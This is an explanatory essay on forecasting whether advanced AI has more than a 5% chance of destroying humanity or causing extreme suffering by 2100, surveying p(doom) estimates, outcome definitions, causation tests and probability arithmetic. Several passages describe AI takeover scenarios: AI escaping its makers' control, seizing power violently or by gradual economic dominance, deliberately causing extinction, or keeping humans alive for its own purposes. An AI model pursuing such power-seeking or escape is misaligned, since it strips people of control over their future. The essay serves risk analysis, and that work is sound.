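# Forecasting whether advanced AI has more than a 5% chance of destroying humanity or causing extreme suffering before 2100

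## What the question asks and how to read a probability of catastrophe

For some years, researchers, forecasters and public figures have estimated the chance that artificial intelligence will kill everyone or ruin humanity's future in some other lasting way. These estimates are informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term began in the rationalist community, an online group interested in reasoning and AI risk. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly about AI.

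Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then at its rival Anthropic, announced that he had resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human goals), publicly backed him. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reproduces Hubinger's post on the chance of AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low, but worried that later systems might improve themselves into superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), which Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according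 to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

People soon compared Hubinger's figure with estimates of different outcomes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, likened it to the results of a 2022 survey of AI researchers, whose typical answers were 5% for extinction or something similarly severe and 10% for a version about losing control of AI. But the survey questions had no ten-year limit, and they included outcomes in which people survive. A 10% chance that humanity will one day permanently lose control of its future is a much milder claim than a 10% chance that everyone will be dead by 2036. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), also misattributed the 10% to Coxon. Coxon's own warning, that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, gave an earlier date and no probability.

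### What a forecaster has to fix

The question is whether advanced AI has more than a 5% chance of destroying humanity or causing extreme suffering before 2100. To answer it, a forecaster has to specify what counts as the outcome, what part AI must play in it, the time horizon, the conditions the forecast assumes, and whose belief the probability represents.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) explains that some people who give a p(doom) mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The mathematician Timothy Gowers states at the start of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that he means only extinction by AI. The choice of definition can move a person's estimate from one side of 5% to the other. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, credits Hubinger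 with at least naming a clear outcome. Lambert considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but thinks the probability of AI-caused disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, is well worth debating.

Either destroying humanity or causing extreme suffering would count, so the combined probability is at least as high as that of the likelier outcome. A forecaster who gives extinction a 6% chance has therefore answered yes, whatever they think about suffering. Public figures seldom give a probability for extreme suffering.

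A forecast also depends on what role AI must play in the catastrophe. GDN Online noted that Hubinger did not explain how AI would wipe people out. A system might escape its makers' control, or a person might use an obedient system to design a pathogen. A forecaster who counts only the first case will give a lower probability than one who counts both.

If all humans are dead by 2036, humanity has been destroyed before 2100, so Hubinger's probability for the full question must be at least as high as his figure for 2036. A high probability by 2100 doesn't imply a high one by 2036, so a person can consistently give 20% for the later date and 1% for the earlier one.

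The table lists some well-known estimates with the terms each person gave. The figures for Christiano, Krakovna and Legg come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues superhuman AI would kill everyone. Hinton's come from two Fortune articles, published in 2025 and 2026, and Amodei's comes from Axios.

| Person | Date | Probability | Outcome | Horizon or condition |
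|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 2025 | 10% to 20% | AI takes control from people | none given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2026 | 10% to 20% | human extinction | within 30 years |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given |
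| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | 2023 | 20% | most humans die | within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | 46% | humanity has irreversibly messed up its future | the same |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | about 20% | she herself dies from AI | before 2100 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | extinction or human suffering | within a year of roughly human-level AI |

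Christiano's two figures are the clearest example in the table of how the definition of the outcome affects the estimate. He gave both on the same date and for the same horizon, but his figure for the broader outcome is more than double the other. Legg's answer, now fifteen years old, is the only one here that addresses suffering. He thought prolonged suffering "quite unlikely" because a superintelligent machine that set out to get rid of people would do it efficiently.

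Hinton's range is hard to interpret for a different reason, because it is unclear what he uses the number for. In 2024 he said that his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50%, but that he quoted 10% to 20% because he gave weight to people who thought it lower. He repeated the 10% to 20% in October 2026, for extinction in the coming decades, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called it unscientific. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), which relays an interview in *The Guardian*, reports that Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. He had told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in 10 or fewer. If the percentage stays the same while the period shrinks to a third of its length or less, the risk per year is several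 times higher, which the percentage alone does not show.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The probability of a one-off event is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given what they know. A coin can be tossed many times to estimate how often it lands heads, but humanity will go through this century only once, so there is no frequency to measure.

A choice between two tickets for the same prize shows what a 5% probability means here. One ticket pays out if a blind draw from an urn of 100 balls, 5 of them red, produces a red ball. The other pays out if advanced AI destroys humanity or causes extreme suffering before 2100. A person who prefers the AI ticket thinks the catastrophe is more than 5% likely, a person who prefers the urn ticket thinks it is less likely, and a person with no preference thinks it is exactly 5% likely. To find a person's exact number,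 one would add or remove red balls until they had no preference, but a single choice is enough to tell whether their number is above 5%.

A self-interested person would take the urn ticket whatever they believed about AI, because they couldn't use the prize if an AI catastrophe killed them. The comparison works only if the chooser imagines a prize worth the same in either case, such as one given to an observer on another planet, or simply asks which of the two events they think is more likely.

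Thinking in tickets also shows that a vague belief can be enough to answer the question. Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", as Chivers (2026) words it in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He also said that nobody knows how to make a good estimate, and that it would be silly to say 1%. Someone with this vague belief still knows which ticket to take. Legg's 2011 range is harder to place because its lower end is exactly 5%.

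### Conditional and unconditional probability

Many quoted figures carry an "if" that drops out in the retelling. A conditional probability is the probability of an outcome given that something else happens. Write D for the catastrophe and S for the arrival of superintelligence before 2100. The unconditional probability of D is then

P(D) = P(D given S) × P(S) + P(D given no S) × P(no S).

In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute, put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if someone builds superintelligence. A reader might accept that figure, assume the catastrophe would also happen before 2100, and think superintelligence is 40% likely by then. If the reader also gives lesser AI a 1% chance of causing catastrophe when superintelligence isn't built, the total is 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.60, or about 21%. With the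 other numbers unchanged, the total is below 5% only if the chance of superintelligence is below about 8%. For someone who puts the danger at 1% with or without superintelligence, the total is 1% whatever they think about timing. So two people may disagree about P(D) because they disagree about how soon the technology will come or how dangerous it would be, and a reader can't tell which from their p(doom) figures alone.

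Bengio's July 2023 estimate of about 20% is a rough example of this arithmetic. His inputs included a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance that the AI, or people using it, would then turn it against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so his other considerations must have lowered the estimate.

The probability of catastrophe also depends on how society responds, and for policy this may be the most important condition. The If Anyone Builds It page objects to single p(doom) figures for this reason. Two hypothetical forecasters could both say 80%. One thinks catastrophe is 80% likely whatever governments do. The other thinks it is 90% likely if governments stay out and 5% likely if they step in, with only a 12% chance that they step in. The second forecaster's total is also about 80%, but only the second believes that government action could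 remove nearly all of the danger.

Christiano's recent statements show how easily conditional and unconditional claims get mixed. In September 2026, as he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment" he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. That is a strong conditional claim. Chivers also reports that he sees a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, a claim with no such condition. Neither statement updates the percentages he gave in 2023.

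### Calibration and scoring

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they gave a 10% chance should happen. Checking this requires many events, because a single outcome can't show whether a 10% forecast was right or wrong. Good calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

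Extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts against the outcome. Evidence about a forecaster's calibration must therefore come from other questions. Critics such as Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, doubt that a track record on those questions carries over to forecasts of extinction.

Calibration concerns a record. A proper scoring rule concerns motive: it is a formula under which forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they really believe. The best-known one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who privately believes 5%. If she states 5%, she expects a score of

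0.05 × (1 − 0.05)² + 0.95 × (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0475.

The same sum gives 0.0500 whether she exaggerates the risk to 10% or plays it down to zero. She does best by stating what she actually believes, whatever that is, because when she believes p and states q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p.

Some reasonable-looking scoring formulas lack this property. If the judges scored her on the plain gap instead of the squared one, her expected penalty would be 0.05 + 0.90q, so she would do best by reporting zero even though she believes the risk is 5%. The Brier score gives her only a weak incentive to be accurate at this end of the scale, since reporting zero instead of 5% raises her expected penalty by just 0.0025. Forecasters of rare events therefore need some other reason to choose carefully between 1% and 5%.

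### Who gives the estimates

AI researchers know the technology, but few have a forecasting record, and they usually answer surveys only once, with no reward for accuracy. Superforecasters are generalists who have done unusually well on short-range questions about politics and economics, but they have no record on events of this kind or this far ahead. Safety specialists have thought longest about how a catastrophe might unfold, and many chose the work because they already thought the risk was high. Traders on prediction markets bet money on their views.

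Public figures give their estimates in interviews and posts, each answering a slightly different question, and their incentives are hard to judge. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Coxon claimed that executives instead tone down their views for the press and are more frightened in private. Lambert thinks working at the leading companies distorts people's forecasts, but he grants that they have repeatedly been right about what AI would be able to do. These observations don't show whether a given estimate is too high or too low, but they are a good reason to ask who gave it and where they work.

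Individual estimates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, put the risk below 0.01% in April 2024. In April 2026 he called it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which still places him near the bottom of the range, though he didn't repeat the number. Lists of p(doom) figures put Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, above 95%, with no date. The website for his book carries a disavowal of the even higher "99.999" that Hinton once attributed to him. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien were still campaigning for the book's thesis in September 2026, in an anniversary post titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

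People's estimates also change. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his had risen from about 20% to above 80% in two years.

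## What counts as destroying humanity or causing extreme suffering

Forecasters define an AI catastrophe in several ways, and a future can meet one definition but not another. Most definitions are about deaths, loss of control or loss of humanity's prospects. A separate literature covers suffering, with different terms and very few numerical estimates.

### Definitions from global catastrophe to extinction

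A global catastrophe is an event that, within five years, kills more than 10% of everyone who was living when those five years began. With roughly 8 billion people in the world, that means more than 800 million deaths. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 3% to 6% of the world's population, so it would not qualify. The damage need not be permanent. AI would have caused a global catastrophe if it killed a billion people in the 2040s, even if the survivors had rebuilt everything by 2080.

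Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose control over their future for good. It is hard to turn into a forecasting question because control has no obvious unit. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to do so in a 2023 project with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a question about the year, if any, by which AI would be "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". AI's power advantage over people would have to be at least as large as the one people held over other animals and plants in 2023. Some participants said this would not necessarily be bad, since people might choose to leave most decisions to AI advisers that served them well. Forecasters therefore have to judge separately whether such a shift in power would be a catastrophe.

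Existential catastrophe is the broadest of the terms that require permanent damage. The philosopher Toby Ord defined existential risks in 2020 as "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a permanent collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia, such as a totalitarian regime that never ended.

In the 2023 study, unrecoverable collapse means that either world output stays below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or the human population stays below 1 million. Either condition must begin before 2100 and last at least a million years without a break. Rosenberg and colleagues use "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or a collapse of this kind, a much narrower definition than Ord's.

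The limit on output is harder to meet than it may look. Shared among 8 billion people, $1 trillion is $125 each per year, or about 34 cents a day. One sceptic in the study concluded that an economy this small would mean at least 85% of the current population had died. The same participant had earlier raised their forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%, partly because they noticed that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last people died in 2120 or 2220. They then lowered it to 0.2%, partly because they had worked through the output limit.

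Extinction is the end of the human species, but studies define it differently. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute ran in 2022, defined it as fewer than 5,000 people alive. The 2023 study set no population threshold but specified who counts as human. A creature qualifies if an unbroken chain of live births connects it to the people of 2022, if it could have viable offspring with them, or if at least half of a hypothetical panel of 100 biology professors would identify it as *Homo*. The study would not treat the disappearance of biological humans as a catastrophe if everyone chose to become a digital being. This exemption depends heavily on the change being chosen, and a panel decides borderline cases.

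The table applies the definitions to some hard cases. It assumes that AI was the cause in each of them.

| Case | Global catastrophe | Permanent disempowerment | Existential catastrophe in Ord's sense | Unrecoverable collapse in the 2023 study | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules for good over a comfortable humanity | no | yes | probably | no | no |
| 3,000 people survive a sudden disaster and their descendants rebuild | yes | no | no | no | yes with the 5,000 line, otherwise no |
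| 3,000 people survive and their descendants never number a million | yes | only if AI keeps control | yes | yes | yes with the 5,000 line, otherwise no |
| A war or pandemic kills a fifth of humanity within five years and the rest recover | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Everyone willingly becomes digital | no | no | no | no | not in the 2023 study |

An outcome can meet a "narrower" definition without meeting a "wider" one. A bloodless takeover can be an existential catastrophe without being a global one. So can extinction, if humanity died out over two centuries because too few children were born, with no five-year period in which unusually many people died. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the wider outcome is at least as likely as the narrower one.

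Forecasters' probabilities depend heavily on which outcome they are asked about. The median expert in the XPT gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 and a 12% chance that it would cause a global catastrophe. In the 2023 study, the sceptics' median was 0.12% for existential catastrophe and 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's medians were 20% and 32%. Changing the outcome therefore multiplied the sceptics' figure by about eight and the concerned group's by only 1.6. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons why sceptics might think mass death is much more likely than extinction or collapse: killing many people could serve some other goal, people in remote areas are hard to reach, and society might respond once a disaster was under way. For both outcomes, the sceptics' median was far below 5% and the concerned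 group's was far above it, so the choice of outcome can explain only part of their disagreement.

### AI rule over a surviving humanity

One critic of the 2023 study objected that its definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from AI takeover. The critic argued that an AI that seized power would have no reason to let the economy shrink. It would expand production enormously and probably keep some humans alive. This outcome would meet neither of the study's numerical thresholds, even though people would have lost nearly everything they could have hoped to control.

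The critic gave several examples. AI systems might take over violently and kill billions, then leave the survivors a billionth or a trillionth of all resources. That share could still support an enormous human population, because the total would include resources from far beyond Earth. AI systems might instead ally with a powerful country and gain influence until their human allies no longer mattered, without ever having a reason for mass killing. Or they might receive legal rights, compete peacefully and slowly earn most of the world's wealth. The critic conceded that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful versions were, since everyone alive at the time could have a full and prosperous life.

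The researchers replied that they had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but, after interviewing experts, could not find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's potential. Their advisers from the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The researchers also pointed to the question about 60% of humanity dying, where the gap between the groups had remained large. They agreed that the next step was to define control over resources and power, and welcomed a suggestion from the critic to ask whether the AI systems in charge could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to.

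The reply defends the study well as a comparison of two groups, but it is a weaker defence of the 20% and 0.12% as estimates of everything that might go permanently wrong. Those figures leave out a bloodless takeover, and so does the question about 60% of humanity dying. If the critic's ratio is right, someone who puts the probability of the study's outcome at 1.25% should put the probability of any existential catastrophe from AI takeover at 5%. However, the ratio is one person's judgement, and other forecasters expect a takeover to kill nearly everyone.

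The definition of the outcome can change a forecast by 10 percentage points. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans do not go extinct, for example because the AI keeps them for trade with distant aliens. The participant tentatively gave such a takeover a 10% chance. The lower forecast therefore did not reflect greater optimism about who would end up in control.

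Whether a comfortable humanity under AI rule has been "destroyed" depends partly on what the word means. Sotala and Gloor (2017) distinguish literal extinction from "value extinction", in which some form of humanity may survive but an AI controls the future according to values that all people today would consider worthless. People who care most about what humanity might achieve over millions of years may find the two about equally bad. In ordinary speech, though, a thriving population of billions has not been destroyed, whoever governs it. An online poll on the meaning of "doom" fits this usage, since about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment, but the sample is too small to settle the question.

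The plainest reading of "destroying humanity" is extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Forecasters can also count disempowerment, but they should give it a separate probability so that readers can see how much of the total depends on it.

### When AI counts as the cause

A person might use an AI model to design a virus, or a military AI system might misclassify harmless signals as an attack and set off a nuclear war. In both cases AI contributes to the disaster but people make some of the decisive choices, so a forecaster needs a rule for deciding when AI counts as the cause.

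Rosenberg and colleagues used a counterfactual test. They count AI as the cause of an existential catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of researchers would believe that the catastrophe would not have occurred without developments in AI technology after 2022. The panel would consist of researchers at Open Philanthropy, the study's funder, with half working on global health and well-being and half on risks to humanity's long-term future. The panel is hypothetical and could not meet after an actual extinction, but the rule means that all the forecasters are estimating the same thing.

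Whether AI caused a pandemic depends on how much it helped. Suppose a small group with little training in biology follows a model's instructions and releases a virus that kills nearly everyone. AI caused the pandemic if the group could not have made the virus without it. AI would not be the cause if skilled virologists had made the virus and used the model only to tidy up their notes. The study included a similar example in its notes to another question, about smaller disasters before 2030. A terrorist attack would count if AI was used to build a much more dangerous bioweapon than would otherwise have been available, but the use of AI drones in the war in Ukraine would not, since similar violence could plausibly have happened without them.

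War is harder to judge. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system, built without modern AI, falsely reported incoming American missiles. If an AI-based system made the same mistake in 2040 and a nuclear war followed, the panel would have to decide whether older equipment would have made it too. A country might also bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence, and the conflict might escalate until civilisation collapsed for good. That war would pass the test because it would not have happened without recent AI, but many people would hesitate to say that advanced AI had destroyed humanity when every AI system involved had done what its operators wanted.

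The counterfactual test can also exclude catastrophes that AI seems clearly to have caused. Imagine that an AI system kills everyone in March, and that an unrelated engineered virus, already spreading silently, would have killed everyone in April. Without AI, humanity would still have gone extinct a month later. Whether this case passes the test depends on whether "the catastrophe" means the particular deaths in March or extinction in general. Philosophers and lawyers have long known about this problem, but it probably matters little for a single extinction forecast, because two independent catastrophes of that size would seldom coincide. It could matter more for a collapse with many causes, such as a war, a failed harvest and a cyberattack that each made the others worse. The requirement of 80% agreement would probably exclude some of these cases, since a catastrophe that three quarters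 of the panel blamed on AI would not count.

In a separate survey, the participants gave probabilities for three ways in which AI might cause extinction by 2100. For people deliberately using AI to cause it, the median was 0.5% in the concerned group and 0.03% among the sceptics. For AI causing it intentionally, the medians were 12% and 0.02%. For accidents and side effects that neither people nor AI intended, they were 3% and 0.01%. Deliberate misuse was the most likely of the three for the sceptics, but leaving it out would make little difference to the concerned group and would not move either group across 5%. It could matter to someone whose estimate is near 5% and who worries mainly about terrorists or governments.

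People commonly say that nuclear weapons could destroy humanity, even though a person would have to launch them. Similarly, if a virus that people could not have made without AI destroyed humanity, that should count as destruction by advanced AI. A war over data centres is a more doubtful case, and a forecaster who counts it should say so.

### What makes suffering extreme

Forecasters have no standard definition of extreme suffering. The closest concept is an s-risk, or "suffering risk", which David Althaus and Lukas Gloor set out in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016). They observed that discussions of humanity's future tend to consider only extinction and utopia. Humanity might also survive in a terrible condition, and futures in which humans go extinct may contain very different amounts of suffering.

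DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* quotes a definition of s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". A common threshold is more suffering than has existed on Earth so far. Some writers also require that the amount be significant compared with all the suffering they expect in the future. Under that requirement, an event that would count as an s-risk if little other suffering were expected might not count if a lot were.

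To forecast "extreme suffering", a person has to specify at least how intense the suffering must be, how many victims there must be, how long it must last and whose suffering counts.

Writers on s-risks often discuss intensity by starting from Nick Bostrom's classification of risks by scope and severity. An existential risk affects all future generations and is "terminal" in severity. The Future of Life Institute's *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018) discusses risks whose severity goes past terminal to "hellish". An introductory essay, *S-risks*, describes a hellish risk as one that makes lives worse than non-existence and affects more beings than would otherwise have existed. This standard is demanding, since poverty, boredom and political repression can make people very unhappy, but most people who endure them still prefer to live.

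The definition also needs a minimum number of victims and a minimum duration, and the s-risk standard sets both extremely high. If a regime used AI to torture 100 million people for ten years, almost anyone would call that extreme suffering. But it would add little to all the pain in the history of life on Earth, which includes hundreds of millions of years of animal life, so a forecaster who takes "extreme suffering" to mean an s-risk would exclude it. The ordinary sense of the phrase, with a minimum of perhaps a hundred million victims over several years, seems more faithful to the question. That minimum is arbitrary, but so is the 10% in the definition of a global catastrophe.

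The s-risk standard is also hard to apply with a deadline of 2100. The humans alive between now and then are unlikely to suffer more than all earlier creatures put together. An s-risk would therefore need either huge numbers of other victims this century or an event this century that made the suffering unavoidable later. If AI seized control in 2080 and began to fill other star systems with miserable minds in 2300, the cause would come before the deadline but nearly all of the suffering would come after it. The phrase "causing extreme suffering before 2100" could be read to include or exclude this case.

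Definitions may vary most in whose suffering they count. People who work on s-risks usually include animals and digital minds, meaning computer systems that have experiences. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* mentions work on expanding the "moral circle" so that future humans and AI systems will be less likely to cause such beings to suffer in pursuit of other aims. If animals count, a forecaster has to consider farming, which already kills tens of billions of land animals a year, many after short lives in cramped conditions. By making intensive farming cheaper, AI could add billions more animals without any AI system turning against people and without most people noticing a catastrophe. Only the added suffering would be due to AI.

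Nobody has established whether a computer system can suffer, so the forecaster has to estimate both the probability that people or AI systems will run huge numbers of badly treated digital minds by 2100 and the probability that those minds can suffer. With invented figures of 10% and 20%, the probability of mass digital suffering is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%, though it is zero for someone certain that machines can't suffer.

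### Ways AI might cause it

DiGiovanni, following the researcher Tobias Baumann, divides s-risks into three types. One type, incidental s-risks, consists of side effects of pursuing a large-scale goal. For example, an AI might run vast numbers of simulated minds to test its plans and be indifferent to what they felt. Althaus and Gloor were particularly concerned about space colonisation, by humans or by misaligned AI, because it could lead to far more beings than Earth could hold.

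Agential s-risks come from intentional harm by beings with great power, which might be humans or AI systems. A dictator with obedient AI systems could watch and punish everyone in the country without needing the loyalty of an army or a police force. In one of the takeover scenarios from the critic of the 2023 study, AI keeps people alive because it has some desire that involves them, such as gloating or making them do something they never agreed to.

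Natural s-risks arise without any agent's involvement. The usual example is the suffering of wild animals. AI matters here mainly because it could spread wildlife to other planets or, if it went well, reduce the suffering. AI could therefore increase or reduce s-risks, and Sotala and Gloor discuss both the suffering a superintelligence might prevent and the suffering it might cause.

Safety work that lowers the risk of extinction from AI could in principle raise the risk of suffering by these routes. An AI whose goals don't involve minds of any kind might kill everyone, which would end human suffering. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who has long written about future suffering, has argued that an AI that almost shares human values could cause more suffering, because it might keep creating humanlike minds but get something important about their lives wrong. His argument doesn't establish how likely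 such a near miss is.

### The few estimates of suffering

Published probabilities for AI-caused suffering are rare. Writers on s-risks have mostly argued that such outcomes are possible, very bad and neglected, and they can make that case without estimating a probability. Survey questions about "extremely bad" outcomes usually give extinction as the example and don't separate out suffering.

In a 2011 interview quoted on the website of If Anyone Builds It, the interviewer asked Shane Legg about the consequences of "badly done AI", with human extinction as the "negative" case and human suffering as the "extremely negative" one. Legg argued that a machine trying to get rid of people would be too efficient to make them suffer for long, and said he did not expect anyone to deliberately design machines to maximise human suffering. These points are fair for the cases they address, but they don't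 cover an AI that has some use for people, a human ruler who uses AI to oppress them, or victims who are not human. Legg also gave no percentage for suffering, so his answer can't be compared with a threshold such as 5%.

In the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the probability of an outcome milder than extreme suffering, in which powerful AI exists, humanity does not go extinct or lose half its population, and well-being falls below 4 out of 10. They measured well-being by the average score that people give their own lives in the median country, when countries are ranked by that average. For 2020 to 2022, that country was Bolivia, with 5.684. For a fall below 4 mainly because people intentionally used AI to cause great harm, such as by creating a global surveillance state, the concerned group's median probability was 2% and the sceptics' was 4%. For a fall that humans did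 not intend, the medians were 1% and 2.5%.

The sceptics gave the higher figures. The concerned group put more probability on extreme futures, both good and bad. Their median probability of a future with well-being above 8 out of 10 was 38%, compared with 13.5% for the sceptics. The sceptics put more probability on the middle of the range, which includes futures that are bad but survivable.

A score below 4 is a poor measure of extreme suffering. People in Afghanistan and Lebanon already rated their lives below 4 on average in the same period. A world in which half of all countries were like that would be much worse than today's, but most people in it might still find life worth living. The measure also has no minimum duration, so a brief decline would count. It omits animals and digital minds, so it could miss some of the futures that worry people most.

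In a longer-range question, participants gave the probability that at least one of six bad outcomes would happen within the next thousand years: the three kinds of extinction, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and the two kinds of fall in well-being. The median answers were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, but the groups differed greatly on when these outcomes were likely to happen.

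| Period | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of the six in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree less over long periods and about a broader set of outcomes. For existential catastrophe before 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. Broadening the outcome while keeping the same deadline reduces the ratio to less than five, and then extending the period to a thousand years reduces it to 1.3. By this rough split, most of the narrowing comes from broadening the outcome. Both groups broadly agree that AI may go badly wrong, but for the period before 2100 the concerned group was thinking mostly of extinction and the sceptics mostly of low well-being.

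Both groups gave forecasts above 5% even for the period before 2100. The typical sceptic put the chance of AI-caused existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand, but gave 7.6% when the list of outcomes included a very unhappy humanity. With only 11 people in each group, the exact figures deserve little weight. But the broader definition moved the typical sceptic above 5%, which no argument did during the eight weeks of the study.

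### The arithmetic of "or"

The full question joins two outcomes with "or". Write A for the destruction of humanity and B for extreme suffering, each caused by advanced AI before 2100. The probability that at least one of them happens is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction is needed because a future in which AI torments people for a decade and then kills them all belongs to both A and B, so adding the two probabilities would count it twice.

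Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction at 3%, the XPT experts' median, and counts nothing else as destruction. The total then exceeds 5% only if the probability of extreme suffering without extinction is above 2%. Someone who has thought carefully about extinction but hardly at all about suffering can easily misjudge the probability of such suffering by two percentage points.

The overlap between extinction and extreme suffering matters because people are more likely to have an opinion about suffering in general than about suffering without extinction. If a forecaster puts extinction at 3% and extreme suffering at 4%, the probability of at least one is 7% if they never occur together and 4% if every extinction also involves extreme suffering. The total is above 5% if the overlap is smaller than 2%, so that fewer than half of the futures with extreme suffering also end in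 extinction. With extinction still at 3%, the total cannot exceed 5% if the overall probability of extreme suffering is 2% or less. If extreme suffering alone is above 5%, the answer is yes whatever the forecaster thinks about extinction.

If the two outcomes were independent, their overlap would be 0.03 × 0.04, or 0.12%, and the total would be 6.88%. Independence is hard to defend, because both outcomes are more likely if powerful AI escapes control, which makes the overlap larger. But an early extinction would leave no people to suffer, which makes it smaller. The safest method is to divide the possible futures into groups that can't overlap, as the 2023 survey did, and add up their probabilities.

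Several people's median probabilities for such groups of outcomes can't be added the way one person's probabilities can. The concerned group's medians for the six bad outcomes before 2100 add up to 23.5%, but their median for "at least one of the six" was 35%. Different people worry about different outcomes, so each median can be low even when most of the group think at least one of the outcomes will probably happen. The sceptics' medians happen to add up to almost exactly their direct answer of 7.6%.

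About 6.5 points of the sceptics' 7.6% come from low well-being, and only 0.06 points from extinction. If only extinction counts as destruction, about three quarters of their low well-being probability would have to be for *extreme* suffering for the total to exceed 5%. The share seems likely to be much smaller, because the limit for low well-being is as loose as 4 out of 10. If it were one tenth, the total would be about 0.7%.

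## How the 2100 deadline and the pace of AI progress change the number

Once a forecaster has settled which outcomes count, the deadline determines how many years of risk to add together. Write h for the chance of a catastrophe in a single year, given that none has happened before. Statisticians call this a hazard rate. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − h. If every year is equally risky, the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − h)^T, and the chance of a catastrophe at some point in those years is

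1 − (1 − h)^T.

There are 74 years from the start of 2026 to the end of 2099. For the total risk to be 5%, the annual risk h must be 1 − 0.95^(1/74), which is about 0.07%, or 1 in 1,400. At 0.03% a year the total is 2.2%, and at 0.14% it is almost 10%.

At the same yearly risk, a later deadline means a higher total risk. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, has asked one version of its extinction question about "the next 100 years". At a constant yearly risk, 5% over 100 years is equivalent to 3.7% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. A forecast for a fixed date should also shrink as the date approaches. Someone who gives 5% in 2026 and assumes a constant risk is estimating about 0.07% a year. If they reach 2050 without a catastrophe, the same yearly risk gives 3.4% for the remaining 50 years. If they still say 5%, they have raised their estimate of the yearly risk.

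People sometimes add a deadline to an estimate that had none. Dario Amodei put the chance of things going very badly at 25% and gave no date, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes this as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

### Why the yearly risk is unlikely to be constant

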